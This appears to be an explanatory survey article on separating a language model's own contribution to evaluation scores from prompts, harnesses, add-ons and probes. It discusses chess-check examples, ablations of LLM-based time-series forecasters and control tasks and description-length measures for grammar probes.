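# How much of an evaluation score belongs to the language model itself

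## What an evaluation score combines

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. Repeating that step produces text. Researchers measure what these models can do mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A benchmark usually gives each model one score, which developers, buyers and regulators tend to treat as a property of the model.

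An evaluation score depends not only on the model but also on how the task is written, how text is sampled from the model, how an answer is extracted from that text, and any other software built around the model. Changing any of these other factors can change the score even if the model stays the same. To find out how much of a score belongs to the model, researchers hold some factors fixed and vary the others. They also have to define "belongs to the model", and they disagree about the definition.

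### One test item, from raw data to recorded score

In a hypothetical test, the raw data for each item is a chess position, and the question is whether Black's king is in check. The answer is yes for half of the positions, so guessing would score about 50%.

The model's contribution to an evaluation score is its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. Developers first train the network to predict the next token across a huge body of text. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Most developers then fine-tune the base model, changing its weights by training it to imitate examples or by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. A chat model therefore has different weights from the base model it was built on, so a score for one doesn't apply to the other.

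The form in which the position reaches the model is called its input representation. The evaluator could send the list of moves since the start of the game, a grid of letters, or a picture of the board. All three determine where the pieces stand, but with the move list the model has to work that out first. A picture requires an add-on, a separately trained component, which here is an encoder that turns pixels into vectors the language model can accept. If the encoder confuses bishops with pawns, the resulting drop in score is due to the encoder rather than the language model. Plain text also needs processing, by a tokenizer that cuts it into tokens. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, cite an experiment in which cutting the text differently significantly raised models' scores on a set of abstract puzzles.

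Besides the position, the prompt contains an instruction, perhaps some solved examples, and a request to answer "A" for check and "B" for no check. The network returns probabilities, and a sampling rule turns them into text. Greedy sampling always takes the most probable token. Other rules draw tokens at random, so the answer to the same item can be right in one run and wrong in another.

Then a program extracts the answer. If the model writes "Yes, the rook gives check" and the program looks for a lone "A", the program marks the answer wrong. Some evaluators skip the text and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the options. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 12 models on the same 3,679 multiple-choice items under 26 ordinary combinations of option order, prompt format and scoring method. One model's score ranged from 31% to 89%. Switching between reading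 text and comparing probabilities turned more correct answers into wrong ones than changing the option order or prompt format did.

Parupudi uses "harness" for that whole set-up. The word more often means something narrower, the software that runs a model as an agent. This software builds the context, executes the model's actions and determines when to stop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a harness also controls parsing, retries and summarising. It reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a software-engineering benchmark under one harness and 55.4% under another. In the chess test, a harness might let the model run Python with a chess library installed. The model would then write a few lines of code, and the library would find the check. The score could rise to 100%, but it would mostly measure whether the model can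 call a library.

The score also depends on the choice of items. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) separates the abilities that an item requires from extraneous features that make it easier or harder. For example, a model may have seen a famous position in training, or it can guess the right answer to a two-option question. Combining several tasks into one item also distorts the score. If a model gets single additions right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get an item that requires ten correct additions right only about 60% of the time, even though each addition is no harder.

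### Hidden states, probes and ablations

A researcher with access to the weights can examine a language model's internal computation as well as its outputs. The model computes in layers, and each layer produces a vector, called a hidden state, for each token in the input. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from hidden states while the model's weights stay frozen. For the chess test, the researcher would record hidden states for a few thousand chess positions, train a probe to predict whether a king is in check, and score it on new positions.

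A high score means that the hidden states hold the information in a form simple enough for the probe to pick up. The probe may also have learned the task by itself, so careful studies add controls such as random labels or an untrained network of the same design. And the model may make no use of what the probe finds. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn that researchers can decode a feature from a network even when the feature contributes little to how the network functions. An ablation tests whether a part of the system is used by removing or replacing it and checking whether the score changes. The part can be as small as one direction in the hidden states or as large as the entire language model.

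### Three meanings of "the model's own capability"

Some people define the model's own contribution to a score as what it produces through a fixed, simple interface, with one plain prompt, greedy sampling and no tools. Others define it as what a probe can read from the model's hidden states. A broader definition includes whatever limited elicitation can bring out, where elicitation is the effort spent on getting a model to show an ability. Suppose two models take the chess test, and the evaluator elicits their ability by trying ten prompts that allow written reasoning, then fine-tuning on 200 solved positions.

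| | One fixed prompt | Probe on hidden states | After limited elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 51% | 93% | 55% |
| Model B | 51% | 58% | 94% |

With the fixed prompt, both models are guessing. A probe can distinguish check from no check in Model A's hidden states, but nothing the evaluator tried got that distinction into the model's answers. A probe finds almost nothing in Model B's hidden states at the end of the question, but Model B can reach the answer by going through the attacking pieces one at a time in writing. So the answer to "can the model tell whether a king is in check?" is no for both models with the fixed prompt, yes for only A with a probe, and yes for only B with written reasoning.

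Model B's 94% raises a further problem, because the elicitation may have put the ability there. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, gives the case of a model that can add. Explain in the prompt, exhaustively, how to multiply by repeated addition, and the model multiplies. Did the prompt reveal an ability or create one? The survey leaves this open. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) draws a line by calling a capability latent if prompting or steering (intervening on the model's internal activity) can elicit it, and absent if it takes explicit training. The same work defines a capability through an average over queries $q$ and prompts $p$,

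$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P}\,[\,m(M; q, p)\,] \geq \tau,$$

where $m$ is the score of model $M$ and $\tau$ a baseline that the average must clearly exceed. The result must also survive small rewordings. The definition is usable, but somebody has to choose the set of prompts $P$, and a model can pass under one choice and fail under another.

### Competence and performance

Psychologists met this difficulty long before language models existed. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machines, mainly image classifiers. Infants stare longer at a puppet show in which an unsupported object floats, which shows that they expect things to fall. They still drop their toys without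 any sign of concern, because poor motor control keeps the expectation from showing in their behaviour.

Firestone recommends "species-fair" comparisons, which put human limits on the machine, put machine limits on the human, or give each a task suited to it. One experiment used noise patterns that look meaningless to people but that image classifiers confidently label as, say, a crossword puzzle. When people had to choose from the classifier's own list of labels, they picked its label more often than chance would predict, so the classifier's bizarre answer came partly from having to choose from that list.

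Even with this distinction, some failures reflect a model's lack of ability. Nine image networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, which people do easily. Firestone considers constraints that might explain the result, including image sharpness and the available answers, finds that none does, and concludes that the deficit is real.

Talk of what a system "knows" is awkward for a language model, so Millière and Rathkopf redefine competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They then describe three kinds of auxiliary factor that can hide it:

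- *Task demands that have nothing to do with the ability.* Asking a model which of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" is better English requires it to make explicit judgements about grammar. Comparing the probabilities it gives to the two sentences does not, and often yields better results.
- *Limits on computation.* A model that fails when it must answer at once may succeed when it can write out intermediate steps.
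- *Interference inside the network.* Researchers trained a small network on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face). It formed a general method, yet answers it had memorised earlier went on spoiling its test results for a while.

It is hard to decide which demands are auxiliary. Language models did well on letter-string analogies, then did worse when experimenters shuffled the alphabet. The experimenters concluded that the models lacked a general ability for analogy. Defenders of the models replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting, which the models did badly without a code tool. Under Millière and Rathkopf's causal criterion, a demand is auxiliary if the failure arises outside the parts of the system that produce success. This test is sensible, but it needs evidence about mechanisms, because with scores alone a defender can always blame another auxiliary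 factor.

### Success if the model "tried"

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the core function that takes a list of tokens and gives a score to each possible next token. They treat the tokenizer, the sampling rule and the prompt as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where someone inspects a vase. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention. Anything that stays fixed across all evaluations may as well count as part of the model, and sufficiently complex software around the model may amount to a new one.

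They define ability roughly this way: a model is able to do a thing if there is some set of background conditions under which it reliably succeeds, across queries, when its output is best explained as directed at doing that thing. They call this "trying" for short, without insisting that models really try.

The if-clause excludes lucky hits. If a model has been told to output 57 whatever the question, its correct answer to 23 + 34 is no evidence that it can add. Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test, in which the output should change when the relevant part of the input changes (24 in place of 23) and stay the same when an irrelevant part does ("plus" in place of "+"). In the chess test, moving the attacking rook off its file should reverse the answer, but rewording the question should not. The evaluator discards outputs that fail the behavioural test, scores the rest, and repeats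 this under several sets of conditions.

This explains how a model can keep an ability that it seldom shows, as when training has taught it to refuse. The paper also considers training that works perfectly, so that no prompt ever gets the model to attempt hate speech. "If it tried, it would succeed" might still be true, though most people would say that the model had lost the ability. To fix this, the paper suggests requiring that the model have a real probability of taking some action that would lead to success.

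The phrase "there is some set of background conditions" also means that one good set-up is enough to establish the ability, while an evaluator trying to establish its absence would have to rule out every set-up, including the ones nobody has thought of.

### No capability apart from an interface

A contrary view is that the model's own contribution does not exist separately, because a language model does nothing without a prompt and a way of reading its output. Zhang and colleagues argue this for agents on long tasks. The model has access only to the context that the harness constructs and keeps no memory except what the harness puts back, so they count error recovery and long-run coherence as properties of the harness. People read the same score as a fact about the model, the state of the field, or the agent (the model and harness together), but Zhang and colleagues argue that only the last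 reading is well defined under current reporting. *ASI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific research tasks, goes further and concludes that scientific capability "emerges from the interaction between the model and the harness".

Ordinary usage supports both attributing a capability to one part of a system and attributing it to the whole. *Capabilities* (2024), a work of philosophical ontology, locates a student's capability to program in C++ in the student's brain. It also says that the fences, gates and armed guards at a border crossing together have the capability to let people through or stop them. Someone who attributes capability to the model can add that solubility is a property of salt, even though salt dissolves only in a liquid.

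Much of this dispute depends on whether models keep the same order under every reasonable interface, which can be measured. If they do, calling one model better does little harm, but if the order changes, the claim needs to specify the harness. *When Agents Fail* (2026) finds that changing the harness can reverse rankings within a benchmark. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) fits a statistical model to scores from many benchmarks and finds that the effects of models span a range 5.2 times as wide as those of harnesses. This is good evidence that the choice of model usually matters more. But the fit adds a model effect to a harness effect, with no term for particular pairings, so it cannot show how often rankings flip. Zhang and colleagues limit their thesis to long tasks and models of similar strength, and they accept comparisons that fix the harness or vary it systematically.

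### Different purposes need different measurements

Someone who wants to compare models fairly has to choose between testing them all under identical conditions and finding the best conditions for each. Identical conditions are easy to reproduce, but they may suit one model and handicap another. Harding and Sharadin therefore favour finding the best conditions for each model, although this takes more work and people may dispute whether every model got the same effort. Combining published scores does not avoid the choice. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates a single capability score for each model from existing results, acknowledges that prompts, harnesses and computing budgets affect those results.

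Explaining why a model fails a task requires interventions. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, measures performance on a task three times: with no help, with correct answers to the steps the task depends on, and with false answers to those steps. In the chess test, the evaluator would give the model a correct list of where every piece stands. If accuracy rose from 51% to 90%, most of the errors would have come from misreading the board. Probes and ablations can also help explain failures.

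Bounding what a model could do, for example before a release that might let people misuse it, needs the strongest elicitation the evaluator can manage, including fine-tuning. A low benchmark score is weak evidence here because, as *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* points out, it does not distinguish a model that lacks the ability from one that misread the request or one whose safety training suppresses the behaviour. Failed fine-tuning does not prove that the ability is absent either, though Harding and Sharadin treat success after a little fine-tuning as indirect evidence that the original model already had it. Model A, which scored 55% after ten prompts and 200 examples, would look safe if judged only by its answers. Its probe score of 93% is a reason to run a larger fine-tuning experiment before reporting that it cannot do the task.

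## Forecasting systems with the language model removed

The most direct way to test what a language model contributes to a larger trained system is to remove it. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) removed the language model from three systems that forecast time series, which are sequences of measurements such as hourly electricity use or weekly flu cases. Removing it did little harm, and the forecasts often improved slightly.

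### How GPT-2 and LLaMA became forecasters

Developers built these systems hoping that a network trained to predict the next word might have learned something general about sequences that would carry over to numbers. A language model normally takes in vectors that stand for tokens, so each system has a trained encoder that turns measurements into vectors the model can use, and a trained output layer that turns the model's hidden states into forecasts.

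- *OneFitsAll* rescales the series, cuts it into short segments called patches, and uses a linear layer to turn each patch into one input vector for GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI. GPT-2's attention and feed-forward layers, which hold most of its weights, stay frozen. Training adjusts its position vectors and normalisation layers, along with the encoder and output layer.
- *Time-LLM* freezes all of LLaMA, a model from Meta with about 7 billion weights. A trained attention layer re-expresses each patch in terms of word vectors, and summary statistics of the series go in alongside. A trained linear layer produces the forecast.
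- *CALF* has two branches, each with a GPT-2. One GPT-2 stays frozen and receives the series re-expressed in terms of word vectors. The other receives the series more directly, and training gives it low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. The forecast comes from the adapted branch, while extra terms in the training objective pull the two branches together.

Tan and colleagues built three ablations of each system. The first removes the language model and passes the encoder's vectors straight to the output layer. The second replaces the language model with a single attention layer, which lets each position in a sequence draw on the others. The third replaces it with a single transformer block, an attention layer plus a small feed-forward network; GPT-2 is a stack of such blocks. The replacement layers start from random weights and train together with the rest of the system.

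### Results on 13 datasets

The comparison covers 13 datasets and two error measures, so there are 26 cases per system. Mean absolute error is the average size of a miss, and mean squared error averages the squares, which penalises large misses more. At least one ablation beat Time-LLM in all 26 cases, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19. On the Weather dataset, the mean absolute errors were:

| System | With language model | Model removed | One attention layer | One transformer block |
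|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-LLM | 0.270 | 0.272 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| CALF | 0.273 | 0.277 | 0.279 | 0.277 |
| OneFitsAll | 0.254 | 0.272 | 0.256 | 0.256 |

Removing LLaMA from Time-LLM made almost no difference here, and replacing it with one attention layer cut the error by 6%. Training the full system to forecast 96 steps ahead took 3,003 minutes, while the ablated versions took about two minutes. Removing GPT-2 made OneFitsAll 7% worse, but replacing it with a single attention layer recovered nearly all of that loss.

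The headline counts overstate how well the ablations did, because they count a case against the original system if any of its three ablations beats it. If all four versions were equally good, an ablation would come first in three quarters of the cases on average, or 19.5 out of 26. Ablations beat OneFitsAll in 19, about what we would expect if GPT-2 made no difference. In the printed averages, the version with the language model simply removed beat Time-LLM in 16 cases, CALF in 18 and OneFitsAll in 13. These results are good evidence that removing the model does little harm, but weaker evidence that it helps.

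Time-LLM's 26 losses also depend on how well it performed in Tan and colleagues' tests. They measured a squared error of 2.017 on the flu data, while Time-LLM's developers had published 1.435. The published figures would beat the best ablation in 9 of the 16 cases that have them. But Zheng, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Why Large Language Models Can Be Ineffective in Time Series Analysis*, couldn't reproduce the published Time-LLM results either, so the discrepancy probably isn't one team's mistake.

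### Random weights, shuffled inputs and less data

Removing the language model takes away both its pretrained weights and the network that holds them. To separate the two, Tan and colleagues gave CALF's language model random weights and trained it from scratch. Across eight datasets and both error measures, this version had the lowest error in 8 of 16 cases, the original in 3, and a frozen pretrained model without adapters in 5. A frozen random network never had the lowest error. Between the two frozen networks, pretrained weights beat random ones in 14 of the 16 cases, though by about 3% at most. Pretraining therefore left something this system could use, but training the network on the time series made it redundant.

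They also shuffled the input. If the language model supplies a sense of order, shuffling should increase the full system's error more than that of its ablations. On ETTh1, a set of hourly readings from electricity transformers, the increases were similar, at 52% for Time-LLM and 50% to 56% for its ablations. Tan and colleagues conclude that the language models have no special ability to represent sequences. Their flu results fit this less well, since shuffling raised Time-LLM's error by 99% and the ablations' by 73% to 77%. This is a small exception, because that dataset has only 966 time steps and a system can be sensitive to order without forecasting well.

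Pretraining often helps most when data are scarce, so the last test used 10% of each training set. Time-LLM performed about equally well with and without LLaMA. CALF did better without GPT-2 in 12 of 14 cases.

In these systems, most of the accuracy that readers had credited to GPT-2 or LLaMA came from the components around the language model. Tan and colleagues built a forecaster from such components: rescaling, patches, one attention layer and a linear output. It performed about as well as the language-model systems on the smaller datasets. Zheng and colleagues ran similar ablations on four systems and found that replacing the language model with a single linear layer gave the best forecasts on most datasets. They also examined the step meant to translate time series into the model's vocabulary. It moved the centre of the time-series vectors towards the word vectors but left the shape of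 their distribution unchanged, which they call "pseudo-alignment".

### What retraining does to the inference

Write $E(M, a)$ for the error of a system with language model $M$ and add-ons $a$. Let $a_M$ be the add-ons after training with the model in place, and $a_\varnothing$ the add-ons after training without it. The ablation measures

$$\Delta = E(\varnothing, a_\varnothing) - E(M, a_M),$$

which is the model's marginal contribution to that system. An experimenter could instead cut the model out of the finished system and leave the add-ons as they were, measuring $E(\varnothing, a_M)$. The error would probably shoot up, because the output layer has learned to read GPT-2's hidden states, and this would happen even if GPT-2 did nothing useful. Retraining avoids that problem. Its cost is that the add-ons can learn to do the model's job. If GPT-2 and a linear layer can both pick up a daily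 cycle, $\Delta$ is zero, although GPT-2 can pick up a daily cycle.

A $\Delta$ near zero is a good reason to leave the model out of that forecaster, but it is little evidence of what the model could do through another interface. The form of the input alone can change the error, whether or not GPT-2 is frozen. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Pretrained Language Models for Time-Series Forecasting* (Kumavat, Brunner and Flouris, 2026), the error on ETTh1 was about ten times as large when GPT-2 received the numbers as text instead of patches. A probe might also find information in the hidden states that the output layer never used. A language model can also contribute without extrapolating any numbers itself. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which the model reads news or calls a specialist forecasting tool, and removing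 GPT-2 from CALF does not test those uses.

A more damaging objection is that the test may not detect forecasting ability even when it is there. In *From Tokenizer Bias to Backbone Capability*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave one 12-layer network design three sets of weights. The first came from GPT-2's training on text, the second made the network pass its input through almost unchanged, and the third came from training on a large collection of time series. They froze each network, trained new add-ons on a small public dataset, and tested on the same dataset. All three did about equally well, even though the third had certainly learned to forecast. A null result for GPT-2 on the same kind of data is therefore weak evidence that its weights contain nothing useful.

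To make the test more sensitive, Zhang, Feng and colleagues trained the add-ons on about 100 million samples from many domains and tested on datasets left out of the training. Frozen GPT-2 now beat the pass-through network on all seven datasets. On ETTh1, the squared error was 0.802 for the pass-through network, 0.476 for frozen GPT-2, and 0.427 for a network trained on time series with the same add-ons. To measure GPT-2's contribution, they trained the same design from scratch on increasing amounts of data, and it matched frozen GPT-2 after roughly 15 to 50 million samples. They consider this a small benefit for a model of that size. The pass-through network was also a weaker baseline than a single attention layer or transformer block trained from scratch, either of which had usually beaten Time-LLM but which they left out of the comparison.

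### Studies that report a benefit

Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026) give the most direct reply in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, arguing that earlier ablations used too little data, cut off the model's upper layers, and mostly tested on the datasets used for training. They trained a system with full-depth GPT-2 on 55 datasets, then tested it on held-out parts of 10 of them and on 7 new datasets. In the version that keeps GPT-2 frozen, the system forecast better with the pretrained model than with either random weights or no language model on 6 of the 10 familiar datasets and 6 of the 7 new ones.

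The system also receives a text prompt that describes the dataset and gives the minimum, maximum and median of the input window. Leaving out the prompt changes the picture. These are mean squared errors, averaged over datasets:

| | Familiar datasets | Unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with text prompt | 0.471 | 0.524 |
| GPT-2 without text prompt | 0.488 | 0.673 |
| GPT-2 removed | 0.493 | 0.761 |

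Without the prompt, GPT-2 is barely better than no language model on familiar datasets, and on unseen ones its lead shrinks from 0.237 to 0.088. Using a written description is a real contribution, and a language model should be good at it, but the original systems were built on a different one, a general skill with sequences. Among the unseen datasets, NASDAQ stock data, with 1,244 time steps, accounts for about two thirds of the average gap between the full system and the one with the language model removed.

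Other favourable results come from a different control. Kumavat and colleagues compared frozen pretrained GPT-2 with a frozen random-weight copy and found that pretraining lowered the error on every dataset, from 2.050 to 1.259 on Weather, for example (where 1 is the typical error of a simple seasonal rule). They did not test a version with the model removed, and a frozen random network is easy to beat because it scrambles its input. Qiu and colleagues found that keeping such a network gave a higher mean absolute error than removing it on all 17 of their datasets. On ETTh1, pretrained GPT-2 scored 0.386, only slightly better than the 0.388 from repeating the last observed value. Each score comes from one forecast with one random seed.

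The random-weight control is fairer when both networks are trained. In *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up*, Riachi, Rasul and colleagues (2025) trained T5, a language model from Google, on a large time-series collection, starting from either language weights or random ones. The random networks stopped improving while the pretrained ones were still getting better. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) report that a random version of the small model Qwen3-0.6B needed 6.8 times as many training steps to reach a given error. But Zhang, Feng and colleagues found no clear advantage in starting from GPT-2's text weights when they trained the network on their large collection. These studies use different models, add-ons and tests, so it is hard to say which difference matters. They all measure how good a starting point language weights are for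 further training. A system could benefit from starting with language weights even if a much smaller network would do just as well.

So far, stronger language models mostly don't forecast better than weaker ones, which suggests that skill with language doesn't carry over to forecasting. Zhang, Feng and colleagues got slightly worse results from an 8-billion-weight LLaMA than from GPT-2 on five of seven datasets, and Qiu and colleagues saw no consistent gain from moving to Qwen-3. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (2026) reports a benefit from GPT-2 on chaotic series, but no consistent gain from larger models. Forecasters trained directly on numbers do very well. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review, cites one, TiRex, that reached state-of-the-art results on a broad forecasting benchmark without a language model.

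The original ablation can favour the language model when the inputs change. *MLLM4TS* (2025) repeated it in a system that can take images as well as numbers. With numbers alone, replacing GPT-2 with an attention layer improved forecasts by 2.6%, as Tan and colleagues' results would suggest. When the system also received images through a vision encoder already trained to work with language, keeping the language model improved forecasting, classification and anomaly detection.

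## Grammar probes tested with random labels

A probe, like the add-ons in Tan and colleagues' forecasters, can learn a task by itself. Researchers trained probes to predict parts of speech (noun, verb, adjective and so on) from hidden states, and took high accuracy as evidence that a model had learned grammar. But most English words almost always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can tell from a hidden state that the word is "table" only has to memorise that "table" is a noun. By memorising words this way, it will score well even if the model has learned nothing about how words combine.

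### A random tag for every word

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can memorise. They used ELMo, an early language model with two recurrent layers (which process a sentence word by word) on top of word vectors. Their text came from the Penn Treebank, where each word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and used it wherever the word occurred. If "table" drew "adverb", every "table" in the training and test text became an adverb. ELMo cannot have learned these tags in pretraining, so the probe has to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang trained the same kind of probe once on the real tags and once on the random ones, and defined

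$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real tags} - \text{accuracy on random tags}.$$

On ELMo's first layer, they got these percentages:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

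The larger probes gained 0.1 points on real tags and more than 20 on random ones. They used almost none of their extra capacity for grammar, and cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowered accuracy on real tags. Dropout, a common remedy for overfitting that switches off random units during training, did not make the large probes more selective.

Harder tasks can justify a larger probe. Hewitt and Liang also had probes predict which other word in the sentence each word depends on. A probe with one hidden layer got 92.3% and a simpler one got 89.0%, so the simpler probe probably couldn't extract some of the information. But the larger probe also got 93.0% on the matching control task, so its extra 3.3 points are hard to interpret.

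The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may arise because it is closer to the word vectors, which makes the word easier to identify. They also tested an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word vectors. It reached 96.3% accuracy, close to that of the trained second layer, with a selectivity of 20.6.

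Selectivity can be high even when the layer being probed has learned nothing. The network with the untrained recurrent layer scored 20.6 because trained word vectors were passing through it. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states genuinely encode the property. A selectivity of 26.0 also doesn't mean that 26 points of the 97.2 belong to ELMo. Selectivity is the difference between the scores of two separately trained probes, and the one trained on real tags may have memorised very little.

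*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where Hewitt and Liang's measure fails. Its probe prompts the model instead of adding a classifier, yet it still scored 74.5% on random tags. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The measure assumes that success on random tags comes from the probe alone, but the model's hidden states identify the word, which is most of the information the task requires.

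*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) kept the word-by-word control, while *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted it to a different shortcut. The probes in the second paper predict whether patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another, will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the model's written reasoning, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by about 0.27 on average on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

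### Counting the bits

Hewitt and Liang had to search for probe settings that gave high selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) avoids this search by measuring both a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to reach it.

Suppose Alice has a list of hidden states with their tags, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct tag probability $p$, sending that tag costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is close to zero when the probe is confident and right. But Bob doesn't have the probe yet. In the *online code*, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the tags without any probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible tags. Both then train the same probe on those tags and use it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, and so on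 through 0.2%, 0.4% and eventually all of the data. The total is

$$L_{\text{online}} = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B} \; \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{block } b} \big[-\log_2 q_{b-1}(y_j \mid h_j)\big],$$

where $n_1$ is the number of tags in the first block, $B$ the number of blocks, $h_j$ a hidden state, $y_j$ its tag, and $q_{b-1}$ the probe trained on all the blocks before block $b$. If the hidden states have a simple relation to the tags, the probe finds it early and the later blocks are cheap. Random tags stay expensive because the probe has to learn them one word at a time.

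Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with the large two-layer probe. Code lengths are in kilobits. Sending all the tags without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| Hidden states | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors only | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

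On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones. A word vector identifies the word, which is enough to determine its random tag but not whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. Code length still distinguishes the two tasks because the probe needed far more data to learn the random tags. Across ten probe designs on these vectors, accuracy ranked the tasks incorrectly in eight, while code length ranked them correctly in all ten.

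Their second method, the *variational code*, charges for the probe directly:

$$L_{\text{var}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \sum_{j} \, \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\big[-\log_2 q_\theta(y_j \mid h_j)\big].$$

The first term is the code length for the probe's weights $\theta$, measured by how far their learned distribution $\beta$ differs from a distribution $\alpha$ that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand. The second is the code length for the tags. Training this way also prunes the probe. On ELMo's first layer, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 of the 1,000 units in its two hidden layers, while the one for random tags kept 272 and 260. The two codes gave similar results.

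Code length also separates trained from untrained networks better than accuracy does. On a larger tagged collection, Voita and Titov randomized the weights in ELMo's layers but kept its word vectors. First-layer accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. The word vectors alone needed 462 kilobits, so the trained layer saved 270 and the random layer saved 168. Mixing in the neighbouring words therefore helps a probe a lot, even when the weights are random.

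### Processing a sentence adds no information to it

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the question of whether the probe learned the task or the model encoded it. They define what a probe measures as the mutual information between the tag $T$ and the hidden state $R$,

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag in bits and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains once the hidden state is known. Any probe's average error in bits is at least $H(T \mid R)$, so every probe gives a lower bound on the information, and the best probe gives the tightest. On this view researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however large.

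Then comes a short proof. Let $S$ be the sentence and $f(S)$ the model's hidden states for it. Assume that no two sentences produce the same hidden states, which is very likely when each state is a long list of real numbers. Then $f$ has an inverse, and

$$I(T;S) \;\ge\; I(T; f(S)) \;\ge\; I\big(T; f^{-1}(f(S))\big) = I(T;S).$$

Both inequalities follow from the data-processing inequality, the theorem that computing something from a variable cannot add information about anything else. Since the first and last quantities are equal, the middle one must equal them too, so the hidden states carry exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The same is true of an untrained network, as long as it gives different sentences different hidden states.

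The proof is sound, but the amount of information is the wrong measure of what pretraining achieved, because a model can make information easier to extract without adding any. An encrypted sentence, for example, contains all the information of the original, but a reader without the key can't pick out its verbs. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and end their paper by urging researchers to define "ease of extraction". Voita and Titov's code length is a reasonable candidate, since it accounts for both the difficulty of finding the relation and the errors that remain.

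Pimentel and colleagues' other objection is that the ideal solution to a random-tag task is a lookup table, so choosing probes by selectivity penalises memorisation, although people also have to memorise words to learn a language. Their alternative is to compare the hidden states with a simplified version $c(R)$ that keeps the identity of the word and discards its context. The difference, which they call the gain, is

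$$G = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)).$$

They estimated this gain in eleven languages for BERT, a Google model that learned to fill in missing words, using fastText's fixed vector for each word as the simplified version. In English, uncertainty about a word's part-of-speech tag fell from 3.61 bits to 0.39 with fastText and 0.23 with BERT. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages. In Turkish the estimated gain was negative, which the theory rules out, so the probe must have missed information in BERT's vectors. For grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, BERT did better in all eleven languages, by at most 12% of the total uncertainty. Part-of-speech probes can therefore reach much of their high accuracy without a language model.

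### Encoders that nobody trained

Untrained networks that do well under a probe make a useful baseline. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, tested this on sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into one vector. They combined pretrained word vectors using random weights in three ways: a random matrix followed by pooling, a random recurrent network, and an echo state network (a recurrent network scaled so that the influence of earlier words fades). They trained only a simple classifier on top.

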